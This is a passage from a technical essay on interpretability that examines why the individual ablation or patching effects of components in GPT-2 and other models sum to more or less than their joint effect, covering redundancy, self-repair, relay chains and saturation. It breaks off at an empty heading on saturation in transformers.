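The distance between layers does not by itself explain the excess either. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven pairs of layers. For layers 10 and 11, the separate effects sum to 14.13 against a joint effect of 6.70, but for the equally close layers 9 and 10 they sum to 14.91 against 14.45. For layers 9 and 11, the sum is smaller than the joint effect, at 14.49 against 16.56. The researchers note that the neighbouring and spaced sets contain different layers, so comparing them does not isolate distance as the cause. They also caution that a low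 joint effect does not by itself show that other layers compensate for the loss.

For layers 7–9, the 95% interval for the joint effect runs from 7.72 to 8.46, far below the sum of 24.65. This interval reflects variation between documents but not between training runs, since all the measurements come from a single run.

Accordion also does not measure natural indirect effects. The experiment has no second prompt, so there is no changed word whose effect a component could mediate. Accordion deletes an update instead of replacing it with the value it would have had on another text. Each component is the second run of an entire layer, which is far larger than a head or neuron. The results are strong evidence that the effects of separate removals can sum to more than the effect of a joint removal in a trained language model, but they do not show by how much the indirect effects of a prompt change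 would exceed its total effect.

### Heads and MLPs with a shortfall

For a smaller set of the heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit, the separate effects sum to much less than the joint effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers and the eight backups by setting their outputs to zero. Removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

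Removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from its intact value of 2.57, so they appear almost dispensable. The drop is small because the backups take over much of their function. The backups also seem unimportant as long as the name movers are present. Removing one backup lowers the logit difference by 0.046 on average in the intact model, but by 0.102 once the name movers are gone.

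This shortfall is less surprising because Wang and colleagues selected the eight backups for having a noticeable effect after the name movers were removed. Removing a set of heads chosen this way will tend to do more damage than their separate effects suggest. The result shows that such heads exist, but we can infer little from it about how often a set chosen by other means would have a shortfall.

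Setting a head's output to zero also differs from replacing it with the head's output on another prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used replacement and found that the single-head effects of the same eleven heads sum to 0.65. They do not report the joint effect of all eleven, but they report how each backup head interacts with the three name movers as a group. Seven of these eight interactions are positive, which suggests a shortfall here too.

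These interactions vary widely between heads. The largest, +0.60, is for head 2 of layer 11. Resetting this head raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 once the name movers are reset. Resetting the name movers also increases the effect of head 2 of layer 10 from 0.05 to 0.31. Three of the backups that most resemble name movers have interactions of 0.02 or less, so under replacement they hardly substitute for the name movers.

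The individual effects of all 26 IOI heads sum to more than their joint effect, even though those of these eleven heads sum to less than theirs. The full circuit shows an excess because negative interactions among the earlier heads outweigh positive ones elsewhere.

The early MLPs in GPT-2 small show the same mixture on the task of completing a year. The output measure is the average score of the correct year endings minus the average score of those earlier than or equal to the starting year. Four of the six pairs among MLPs 0 to 3 have an excess, while MLPs 1 and 2 have a shortfall. MLP 0 has an interaction of −0.29 with MLP 1, −0.39 with MLP 2 and −0.36 with MLP 3, and the interaction between MLPs 1 and 3 is only −0.04.

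The two pairs with a shortfall both involve MLP 2, which overlaps in function with its neighbours. All six signs stay the same whether the researchers replace an MLP's output with its average over baseline prompts or with its output on the matching baseline prompt, so the choice between these replacements probably does not determine which pairs have an excess. Ratios are not available for the pairs with MLP 0 because the paper gives their interactions but not the separate effects.

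Only Vig and colleagues have made this comparison for single neurons, and they found that the sum fell more than 90% short of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2. They inserted values into the baseline run, whereas all the excesses above come from removing something from the intact run. Their result therefore doesn't show whether removing neurons one at a time would also give a sum far below the joint effect.

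### The measured cases compared

The table orders the main cases by the ratio of the sum of the individual effects to the joint effect. A ratio above 1 is an excess, and a ratio below 1 is a shortfall. For the eleven name movers and backups, the table gives both the sum and the joint effect as multiples of the sum. Because the rows use different measures, only the ratios can be compared between them, and even these depend on the intervention.

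| Model and task | Components | Direction | Measure | Summed effect | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accordion, general text | second passes of layers 7–18, one layer at a time | removal (deletion) | loss, millinats per token | 53.30 | 13.38 | 3.98 |
| Accordion, general text | second passes of layers 7, 8, 9 | removal (deletion) | loss, millinats per token | 24.65 | 8.07 | 3.05 |
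| GPT-2 small, IOI | 26 circuit heads and 118 other heads, as two groups | removal | logit difference | 6.19 | 3.68 | 1.68 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | head 5 of layer 5 and head 6 of layer 8 | removal | logit difference | 2.30 | 1.79 | 1.28 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 26 circuit heads, one at a time | removal | logit difference | 5.66 | 4.75 | 1.19 |
| Accordion, general text | second passes of layers 7, 11, 15 | removal (deletion) | loss, millinats per token | 16.32 | 16.49 | 0.99 |
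| GPT-2 small, completing a year | MLPs 1 and 2 | removal (average value) | difference in average scores | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 3 name movers and 8 backups | removal (set to zero) | logit difference | 1 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 small, gender bias | all neurons at the profession word | insertion | ratio measure | 4.0 | 112.3 | 0.04 |

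## The case for redundant encoding

Redundancy is the most intuitive explanation for why the indirect effects sum to more than the total effect. Suppose several components carry the same information and the rest of the network needs only one of them. Each component can then produce the whole effect alone, so the separate effects of ten such components would sum to ten times their joint effect.

Trained networks seem to contain a lot of redundancy. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites studies that found it to be common in language models, even for something as abstract as grammatical agreement. Researchers can also delete many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance.

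However, this kind of redundancy produces an excess only when the experimenter inserts values into the baseline run. The clear excesses in GPT-2 and Accordion come from removal, where redundancy has the opposite effect.

### When either component is enough and when both are necessary

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference between the two directions with logic gates. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ are both 0 on the baseline prompt and 1 on the changed prompt. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. With either gate, changing the prompt raises the output from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1, and so is the effect of patching $A$ and $B$ together.

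With the OR gate, inserting either $A$ or $B$ alone into the baseline run raises the output from 0 to 1, so the insertion effects sum to 2. Removing either one alone from the changed run does nothing because the other is still 1, so the removal effects sum to 0.

The AND gate reverses these figures. Inserting one component has no effect while the other is 0, but removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0.

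| | Insertion effects of $A$ and $B$ | Sum | Removal effects of $A$ and $B$ | Sum | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND gate | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the effects of inserting individual components sum to more than the total effect, that fits redundancy. An excess from removing them instead fits an AND pattern, in which the components are all necessary, as with cancer deaths that require both smoking and alcohol.

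The IOI circuit contains heads of both kinds. In the tables of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the removal effects of the 13 heads that detect the repeated name and pass this information on sum to 7.09, while their insertion effects sum to only 0.42. For the three name movers, the insertion effects sum to 4.48 and the removal effects to only 0.20. The circuit's excess of removal effects therefore comes mainly from the heads that resemble an AND gate, and the name movers, which look redundant, add almost nothing to it.

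### Why the two sums average to the total effect

For any two components in parallel, a short calculation shows why an excess in one direction means an equal shortfall in the other. Let $f(s,t)$ be the model's output, where $s$ is 1 if $A$ has its value from the changed prompt and 0 if it has its baseline value, and $t$ does the same for $B$. Assume that $A$ and $B$ carry all of the prompt's influence and that neither affects the other. The two insertion effects then sum to

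$$I = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - 2f(0,0)$$

and the two removal effects sum to

$$R = 2f(1,1) - f(0,1) - f(1,0)$$

Adding these cancels the outputs in which only one component has changed:

$$\frac{I + R}{2} = f(1,1) - f(0,0) = TE$$

The two sums always average to the total effect, so they cannot both exceed it. They are 2 and 0 for the OR gate and 0 and 2 for the AND gate, and the total effect is 1 in both cases.

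This no longer holds if one component feeds into the other. If $A$ affects the output only through $B$, both sums can be twice the total effect.

The insertion and removal sums can also fail to average to the total effect if some of the prompt's influence bypasses both components. Insertion then measures the effects of $A$ and $B$ with the bypass at its baseline value, and removal measures them with the bypass at its changed value. If the bypass simply adds to the output, the two sums average to the joint effect of $A$ and $B$ instead.

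With three or more parallel components, the rule still holds if they interact only in pairs. It can fail if the effect of a pair depends on a third component, as these four examples with a total effect of 1 show:

| Output depends on three components | Sum of insertion effects | Sum of removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if any of them is 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 only if all of them are 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 if at least two of them are 1 | 0 | 0 |
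| 0.5 if one or two of them are 1, and 1 if all are | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The system in the third row is redundant, since it can lose any one component without harm. But its indirect effects don't sum to more than the total effect in either direction, because no single component is enough to change the output. In the last row, the sums in both directions exceed the total effect even though no component feeds into another.

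### Duplicates and dormant backups

Mueller distinguishes two kinds of redundancy using a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, philosophers call this overdetermination. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was.

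In a network, overdetermination corresponds to standing duplication, an OR gate in which both components are active on the changed prompt and either is enough to produce the effect. Preemption corresponds to a dormant backup, which contributes nothing until the primary component is removed.

A dormant backup cannot produce an excess. Let $x$ be 0 for the baseline prompt and 1 for the changed prompt, $P$ the primary component, $D$ the backup and $Y$ the output:

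$$P = x, \qquad D = x(1 - P), \qquad Y = P + D$$

$P$, $D$ and $Y$ are all 0 on the baseline prompt. On the changed prompt, $P$ and $Y$ are 1 and $D$ stays at 0, so the total effect is 1.

Inserting $P$ into the baseline run raises the output to 1. Inserting $D$ does nothing, because its value on the changed prompt is also 0. The insertion effects therefore sum to 1, the same as the joint effect.

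In the changed run, removing the primary component $P$ activates the backup $D$, which keeps the output at 1. Removing $D$ alone has no effect because $D$ is already 0. The individual removal effects therefore sum to 0, but removing both components has an effect of 1. If $D$ replaces only 70% of $P$'s contribution, the individual effects sum to 0.3, which is still less than 1.

A fully dormant backup $D$ has the same value on both prompts, so patching it alone has no effect in either direction and adds nothing to either sum. It also makes the effect of removing the primary $P$ smaller. The averaging rule doesn't apply here because $P$ controls $D$.

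Dormant backups are also hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that in the intact model, a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, the same influence on the output under small changes, and the same removal effect of zero as a component that does nothing. A method that scores components one at a time in the intact model therefore cannot distinguish the two.

Mueller expects removal experiments to find the primary component and miss the backup. This is right only if the backup compensates incompletely, because with full compensation, removing the primary component has no effect either. Heimersheim and Nanda note that compensation is usually incomplete, so the primary component can normally still be detected.

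### Evidence from self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which mapped the IOI circuit and its backup name movers, also reports signs of redundancy among MLPs. Removing any single MLP except the first left GPT-2 small performing the task well, but removing all the MLPs after the first made it unable to do the task.

The MLP result suggests that the effects of removing single MLPs sum to less than the effect of removing them together, as they would if the MLPs were redundant. But small losses from each MLP could also add up to a failure, and removing eleven of the model's twelve MLPs may destroy abilities that have little to do with this task.

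Gong and colleagues found that after they removed the three name movers, the backup name movers' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups therefore repair part of the loss, although they already contribute in the intact model.

Self-repair also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added directly to the score of the model's top-ranked word. They compared these contributions with those in a run without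 the replacement.

In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. This compensation was most closely related to the removed layer's direct contribution at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variation.

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout causes self-repair. The Chinchilla model shows self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, though dropout may still have encouraged self-repair in GPT-2.

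These experiments show that the effect of removing a component can be much smaller than its contribution in the intact model. That would make the sum of removal effects too small, so self-repair cannot explain why that sum exceeds the joint effect in the IOI circuit or Accordion.

Not all self-repair comes from a second copy of the information. McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top-ranked word. When an attention layer that promotes this word is removed, these MLPs lower its score less, which makes up for part of the loss. At layer 23, almost all the compensation came from such MLPs. Normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, can also offset part of a loss. The 70% figure therefore measures how much of the score returns and can't be read as the share of information the network stores twice.

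### What the name movers show

The strongest sign of redundancy in the IOI circuit comes from head 9 of layer 9, a name mover. Its insertion effect (2.575) is much larger than its removal effect (0.294), as it would be for a component of an OR gate.

The insertion effects of the three name movers sum to 4.48, which is probably also more than the total effect. Wang and colleagues report an average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI prompts. The baseline prompts contain neither name, so their average logit difference should be close to zero and the total effect should be roughly 3.6.

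But this doesn't establish that the name movers are redundant. Testing for redundancy requires comparing the sum of their individual effects with the effect of inserting all three together, which is unknown and could also be above 3.6. The two negative name movers lower the total effect, since their insertion effects sum to −2.46.

If the backups duplicate the name movers, each backup should matter more once the name movers are removed. The table shows Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of this change alongside each head's own effects, and includes one negative name mover for comparison. The descriptions of the heads come from Wang and colleagues.

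| Head | Behaviour | Insertion effect | Removal effect | Change in removal effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 10, head 10 | like a name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| layer 10, head 6 | like a name mover | 0.309 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| layer 10, head 1 | like a name mover | 0.257 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| layer 9, head 0 | like a name mover | 0.076 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| layer 10, head 2 | attends equally to both names | 0.126 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
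| layer 11, head 9 | attends equally to both names | 0.030 | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| layer 9, head 7 | attends to the repeated name and writes against it | 0.154 | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| layer 11, head 2 | promotes the repeated, wrong name | −0.361 | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| layer 10, head 7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | about +1.52 |

Four backup heads behave like name movers, and all four have a smaller removal effect than insertion effect, as head 9 of layer 9 does. Yet three of them change little when the name movers are removed. The gap between the two effects therefore does not show that these heads duplicate the name movers.

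A head with only a small gap between its insertion and removal effects may still have a backup role. The gap for head 2 of layer 10 is only 0.074, but this head responds more to the loss of the name movers than any of those four heads do.

A head's layer also limits whether it can be a dormant backup. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so the two backups in layer 9 cannot respond to the loss of the two name movers in that layer. They also cannot respond to the loss of the third name mover, which is in layer 10. These two backups could at most be standing duplicates, and the changes in their removal effects are close to zero.

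The negative name mover has the largest change in the table, larger than the changes of all eight backups combined (1.06). Like the late MLPs in the Chinchilla model, this head compensates for the loss of the name movers by opposing the answer less, rather than by supplying a second copy of it.

This could also explain much of the gap for head 9 of layer 9. Negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to. They cannot attend to "Mary" in the baseline prompt, which doesn't contain that name, so they probably do little to counteract an inserted signal for it. In the changed run, they do counteract that signal, and removing head 9 also removes some of this counteracting effect. This explanation is inferred from the heads' behavior and has not been measured directly.

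Preventing later components from responding changes which heads appear most important. In *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), the ordinary removal effect is 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, but the name movers have the larger effect when some later components are held at their original values.

### Redundancy spread over many components

Clear cases of simultaneous overdetermination, in which several components are each enough to produce the same output, are hard to find. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated one in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add, so each makes a measurable difference.

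In the IOI circuit, according to Wang and colleagues, the induction heads perform the same role as the duplicate-token heads by a different mechanism. Removing heads from either group has a substantial effect, so the model evidently uses both signals. If the two groups were interchangeable, removing a head from either should have little effect.

Components can also look redundant because the prompts are too narrow. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a third neuron predict country names. On prompts that contain both kinds of term, the first two neurons may look like duplicates, although other prompts would show that they respond to different things.

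The gender-bias neurons in GPT-2 provide the most direct test of standing duplication, because Vig and colleagues measured insertion effects. The effects of single neurons sum to only a small fraction of the joint effect. If many neurons could each shift the prediction from "she" to "he" alone, the sum would be far larger than the joint effect. The result therefore rules out widespread duplication of that kind among single neurons, at least on the ratio measure.

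Measuring the effects of neurons one at a time does not rule out redundancy between groups of neurons. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same information and the output switches from 0 to 1 once at least 40 of them have changed. This code still works after losing any 60 neurons. But the output stays the same if we change just one neuron, or if we change all 100 and then restore one. The separate effects therefore sum to 0 in both directions, while the joint effect is 1.

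## The case for one signal counted at several stages

The indirect effects can sum to more than the total effect even if nothing in the model is duplicated. Suppose several components lie along one route from the prompt to the output, and each passes the same signal to the next. Changing any of them changes everything after it, so each component shows the full effect when tested separately. Adding these effects then counts the same signal once for each stage.

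Redundancy produces an excess only when patching inserts a signal, but counting the same signal at several stages can produce one whether patching inserts the signal or removes it. Repeated counting could therefore help explain why the removal effects in the IOI circuit sum to more than the total effect.

### A chain of components

In the simplest case, the input $x$ drives $A$, $A$ drives $B$, and $B$ drives the output:

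$$A = x, \qquad B = A, \qquad Y = B$$

Let $x$ be 0 on the baseline prompt and 1 on the changed prompt, so that the total effect is 1. Inserting $A$ into the baseline run makes $B$ recompute and raises the output to 1. Inserting $B$ also raises it to 1, although $A$ stays at 0. In the changed run, resetting either component lowers the output to 0. The two insertion effects are therefore 1 each and sum to 2, as do the two removal effects, but patching $A$ and $B$ together has an effect of only 1.

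If the whole effect passes through a chain of $n$ stages, the stages' indirect effects sum to $n$ times the total effect. *Scaling Causal Mediation for Complex Systems* (2025) compares such a chain to a series of gates along a water channel and notes that every mediator in it has the same natural indirect effect. If each link multiplies the signal by some factor, the effect of every stage is the product of all the factors. A weak link therefore lowers the effects of all stages equally, so testing the stages one at a time cannot locate it.

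For parallel components, the insertion and removal sums average to the total effect because patching $A$ leaves $B$ unchanged. In a chain, $B$ recomputes after $A$ has changed, so this rule fails. The size of the error is easy to see if $A$ also acts on the output directly:

$$Y = \alpha A + \beta B, \qquad B = A$$

The total effect is now $\alpha + \beta$. In either direction, patching $A$ has an effect of $\alpha + \beta$ and patching $B$ has an effect of $\beta$. The sum of these two effects exceeds the total by $\beta$, which is the influence that passes through both components.

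In any linear network, a component's effect is the sum of the contributions of all routes through it. Let $w(p)$ be the contribution of route $p$ and $n(p)$ the number of tested components on it. Then

$$\text{summed effect} - \text{joint effect} = \sum_{p:\, n(p) \ge 1} \big(n(p) - 1\big)\, w(p)$$

*Optimal testing in linear models with implications for causal inference* (2024) likewise explains that indirect effects through different channels generally do not sum to the total effect, because adding them counts overlapping paths several times.

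When one component reads from an earlier one, their separate effects do not always sum to more than the total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish mediation, in which $A$ acts only through $B$, from a structure in which $A$ acts directly while $B$ boosts or cancels its signal. If $A$ contributes 10 directly and $B$ responds with −4, the total effect is 6, but the separate effects of $A$ and $B$ are 6 and −4, which sum to only 2. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish mediation from amplification, but path patching can because it changes only what one chosen component receives from another.

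Repeated counting needs no nonlinearity, so it can occur even when insertion and removal give identical results. On the Winobias sentences, the two directions agree on average for GPT-2's heads, but they would also agree in a linear chain whose summed effects far exceeded the total effect. The small gap between the heads' summed and joint effects is better evidence against repeated counting there. Either the heads pass little of the signal to one another, or the relays that raise the output cancel those that lower it.

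One could avoid the overcount by defining the effects differently. *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* (2020) defines a mediator's effect as the influence that goes directly from it to the outcome, however that influence reached the mediator. In the simple chain, $B$ then has an effect of 1 and $A$ has an effect of 0. These sum correctly, but $A$'s effect is 0 even though the signal would stop without it. The paper still includes additional terms for the gap between the summed and joint effects, because mediators can also depend on one another.

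### Values carried along the residual stream

The same signal is easily counted more than once in a transformer because the residual stream carries values forward. The 50th number in a word's vector after layer 3 is the 50th number after layer 2 plus whatever layer 3 added, yet Vig and colleagues count the two as separate neurons.

Suppose the change from "nurse" to "man" raises this number in the embedding, no layer alters it, and only the attention heads in layer 12 of GPT-2 small read it. Patching it in the embedding or after any of the first 11 layers then gives layer 12 the same value. Testing these 12 neurons separately therefore gives 12 equal effects from one signal.

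Real layers also write to these numbers, so a value from a late layer includes the results of earlier processing. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component copied from the changed run has already received the correct output of every earlier component. Inserting it can therefore restore the behaviour without restoring the components it depends on.

Vig and colleagues found signs of this persistence in the distilled version of GPT-2. They plotted the separate effects of the first 100 neurons in each layer and saw vertical stripes where neurons at the same position in successive layers had similar effects. The stripes were sparse, but some ran through several layers.

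The stripes could come from residual connections or from chance. To compare the two explanations, the researchers counted stripes between pairs of layers, then shuffled the neurons' positions and counted again. The stripes were less random in higher layers, which the researchers interpret as the model converging on a representation and refining it.

The case for repeated counting is weakest in the embedding and the first layer, where the neuron effects are largest, because the evidence that stripes reflect a carried signal is weaker there than in higher layers. Similar effects also don't prove that two neurons carry the same information. A direct test would be to patch the same position in two layers together and compare the result with the two separate effects. Vig and colleagues do not report such a test.

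The residual stream alone cannot explain the excess in the IOI circuit, because the experimenters there patch what each head adds to the stream. Resetting an earlier head changes what a later head adds only if the later head reads from the earlier one. Repeated counting can therefore explain the circuit's excess only if heads relay a signal.

### Heads that relay the position of a name

In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first and output its position. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". Induction heads at the second "John" use that information to attend to "went", which gives them another pointer to the first "John".

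S-inhibition heads work at the last word, "to". On average, about half of their attention goes to the second "John", where they pick up this information for the name movers.

Wang and colleagues established this connection with path patching, by changing only what the S-inhibition heads copy from each earlier head. To test which information the earlier heads supply, they replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. Using sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The position signal therefore has nearly the same effect at two successive stages, as it would in a chain.

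The most direct evidence of overcounting is the 36 negative interactions between the four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report values from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. For every pair, the effects of removing each head separately sum to more than the effect of removing both together.

The size of these interactions also fits a relay. If an earlier head acts only through the S-inhibition heads, and these carry separate shares of its signal, resetting one of them should remove that share of the earlier head's effect. Its four interactions should then add up to its whole removal effect, with the opposite sign. The published values come close to this for the nine heads as a group:

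| Earlier heads | Number | Sum of removal effects | Sum of interactions with the four S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.90 | −0.77 |
| Induction | 4 | 2.01 | −2.16 |
| Previous-token | 2 | 0.51 | −0.56 |
| All | 9 | 3.42 | −3.49 |

For eight of the nine heads, the interactions add up to between 81% and 117% of the removal effect. For head 8 of layer 5, they add up to 210%, so the S-inhibition heads cannot simply divide its signal into separate shares. The overall match does not prove a relay either, because other causes of negative interaction could contribute to the same totals.

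The removal effects of the S-inhibition heads sum to 3.67, close to the 3.42 for the earlier heads. A two-stage relay would produce two similar sums. Most of the circuit's excess comes from these two groups of heads, whose effects total 7.09.

The same arithmetic, with a change of sign, fits the eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. Negative name movers do less harm when an S-inhibition head is reset. For example, removing head 6 of layer 8 halves the harm done by both negative name movers. When a harmful head relays the signal, $\beta$ is negative, so the interaction is positive, as it is in all eight pairs.

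If the name movers were simply the next stage of the chain, their removal effects should also sum to roughly 3.5, but they sum to only 0.20, partly because self-repair by later heads hides some of their contribution. Repeated counting therefore fits the stages that detect and pass on the repeated name much better than the stage that writes the answer.

GPT-2's early MLPs provide a second test. Hanna and colleagues, who mapped the circuit for completing a year, describe MLPs 0 to 3 as a chain in which each relies on all those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that a pure chain would give every pair a negative interaction. Four of the six pairs have a negative interaction. The positive interaction between MLPs 1 and 2 is unsurprising because MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. But the interaction between MLPs 2 and 3 is also positive, at +0.134,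 even though MLP 3 is supposed to rely on MLP 2.

A chain also limits how large an excess can be. If every route pushes the output in the same direction, patching several components together must have at least as large an effect as patching any one alone. All 36 head pairs stay within this limit. Accordion's second passes and GPT-2's heads as a whole do not, because removing a large set of them can do less damage than removing only part of that set. Repeated counting could partly explain both cases, but some routes must also oppose others, or the remaining components must respond differently once several are removed.

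### What the AND label leaves out

Heimersheim and Nanda classify serial dependence, such as a later head relying on an earlier one, as an AND structure. The label makes sense when components are removed, because resetting either one breaks the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the label to the 36 pairs for this reason.

In a chain, however, the later component gets its value from the earlier one, which need not be true of the inputs to an AND gate, so inserting the later component's value can be enough on its own. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Inserting the head's output into a run on random words does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, but inserting the neuron's value restores the answer.

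The following table compares four arrangements of two components, each with a total effect of 1. In the three chains, $A$ feeds $B$.

| Arrangement | Insertion effects of $A$ and $B$ | Joint insertion effect | Removal effects of $A$ and $B$ | Joint removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel AND gate | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Simple chain | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Chain in which $B$ needs another input, as in "Nobel Peace" | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
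| Chain in which the output needs both $B$ and another input | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

Removal gives the same results in all four, with an interaction of −1, so the negative interactions of the 36 pairs cannot show on their own that the heads form a chain. That conclusion depends on Wang and colleagues' path patching.

The 13 heads in these pairs most resemble the chain in the last row, because as a group they have much larger removal effects than insertion effects. The simple chain would give large removal and insertion effects.

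The baseline prompts probably explain the difference. No name repeats in them, so the heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect. Inserting one head's output can supply a pointer to the place where "John" stood in the changed prompt, but neither "John" nor "Mary" is in the baseline text for the name movers to copy. The relay needs both the pointer and the right names, so the pointer alone has little effect on the difference between the two names' scores.

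*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds an ADDER gate to the AND and OR gates and shows that removal recovers all of an AND or ADDER gate, while insertion recovers all of an OR or ADDER gate. A simple chain would resemble an ADDER, because removal and insertion would each detect every stage. But the individual effects of inputs that simply add together sum to their joint effect, while the individual effects of the stages in an $n$-stage chain sum to $n$ times their joint effect. Patching one component at a time, even in both directions, cannot reveal this difference without also measuring the joint effect.

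### Why the neurons still fall short

The gender-bias experiment is the hardest result to explain by repeated counting. Vig and colleagues added up neuron effects over every layer, which should inflate the sum if a signal carried from layer to layer is counted more than once. Yet the sum was only 1.3% to 5.2% of the joint effect.

Both findings can hold if a signal depends on many neurons within each layer. Repeated counting multiplies whatever the single-neuron tests detect, and if they detect very little, the sum stays small. Let $s$ be the sum of the single-neuron effects in one layer, as a share of the total effect, and let $m$ be the number of layers that repeat it equally. Then

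$$\frac{\text{summed effect}}{\text{total effect}} = m \times s$$

For GPT-2 small, this ratio is 3.6%. If the embedding and the first 11 layers all repeated the same effects, $s$ would be 0.3%. If only the embedding and the first layer did, $s$ would be 1.8%. Either way, neurons in the same layer would have to do at least 50 times as much together as their separate effects suggest. Some of that gap may come from the ratio measure rather than the network.

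The smaller number of repetitions is more realistic. The model predicts the next word from the last word of the prompt, so a value at "nurse" matters only if a later attention layer reads it. Few attention layers remain after a late layer, and none remain after the last. Vig and colleagues also found that 57% of the neurons in the small group that matches the full effect come from the embedding and the first layer, which hold only about 15% of all neurons.

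Insertion effects and removal effects can have very different sums. As an extreme example, suppose the output changes from 0 to 1 only if two numbers in the residual stream both change, and each of 12 successive layers carries both numbers forward, using one neuron for each. Inserting any one of these 24 neurons alone leaves the output at 0, so the insertion effects sum to 0. Removing any one of them returns the output to 0, so the removal effects sum to 24, although the total effect is 1.

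If GPT-2's gender signal were counted at several stages, the effects of removing neurons one at a time would sum to far more than the total effect. If the signal instead survived the loss of any single neuron, those effects would sum to less than the total effect, however many layers carried the signal.

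## The case for saturation inside the network

Two components may carry different information and not feed one another, yet their separate effects can still sum to more than their joint effect. One possible reason is saturation, in which the later parts of the network that read from these components respond less and less as their input grows. A component tested alone then has a large effect because it adds to an input that is still small. When all the components act together, most of their contributions add to an input that is already large, so they change the response less.

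Saturation in this form explains why insertion effects would sum to more than the joint effect. For removal effects to do so, as they do in the IOI circuit, the damage must instead level off as more components are removed, so that the first removal does the most damage.

### Concave and convex responses

Suppose $A$ and $B$ add contributions $x$ and $y$ to a shared input $u$, which starts at 0, and the output is $f(u)$ with $f(0) = 0$. The response is concave if its slope never increases as $u$ grows. Its graph then lies on or above the straight line from the origin to any later point, so for positive $x$ and $y$

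$$f(x) \ge \frac{x}{x+y} f(x+y), \qquad f(y) \ge \frac{y}{x+y} f(x+y)$$

Adding these gives $f(x) + f(y) \ge f(x+y)$, so the insertion effects sum to at least the joint effect. If the response is convex, meaning its slope never decreases, the inequality is reversed.

| Response | Contributions of $A$ and $B$ | Insertion effects | Sum | Removal effects | Sum | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
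| concave: $\sqrt{u}$ | 9 and 16 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 5 |
| convex: $u^2$ | 3 and 4 | 9 and 16 | 25 | 33 and 40 | 73 | 49 |
| threshold: 1 if $u \ge 5$, otherwise 0 | 3 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |

The convex response shows how damage can level off. Removing $B$ from the full input lowers the output by 40, but removing $B$ after $A$ lowers it by only 16. The threshold response in the table acts as an AND gate, though it would act as an OR gate if the threshold were 2 instead of 5.

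These results apply when both contributions push in the same direction. If they oppose each other, a concave response makes the insertion effects sum to less than the joint effect.

A response that never falls as $u$ rises also cannot explain on its own why removing more components sometimes does less damage, as in Accordion and among GPT-2's heads as a whole. As with a chain, this smaller damage requires opposing contributions or some other change in the network.

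### Where a transformer can saturate

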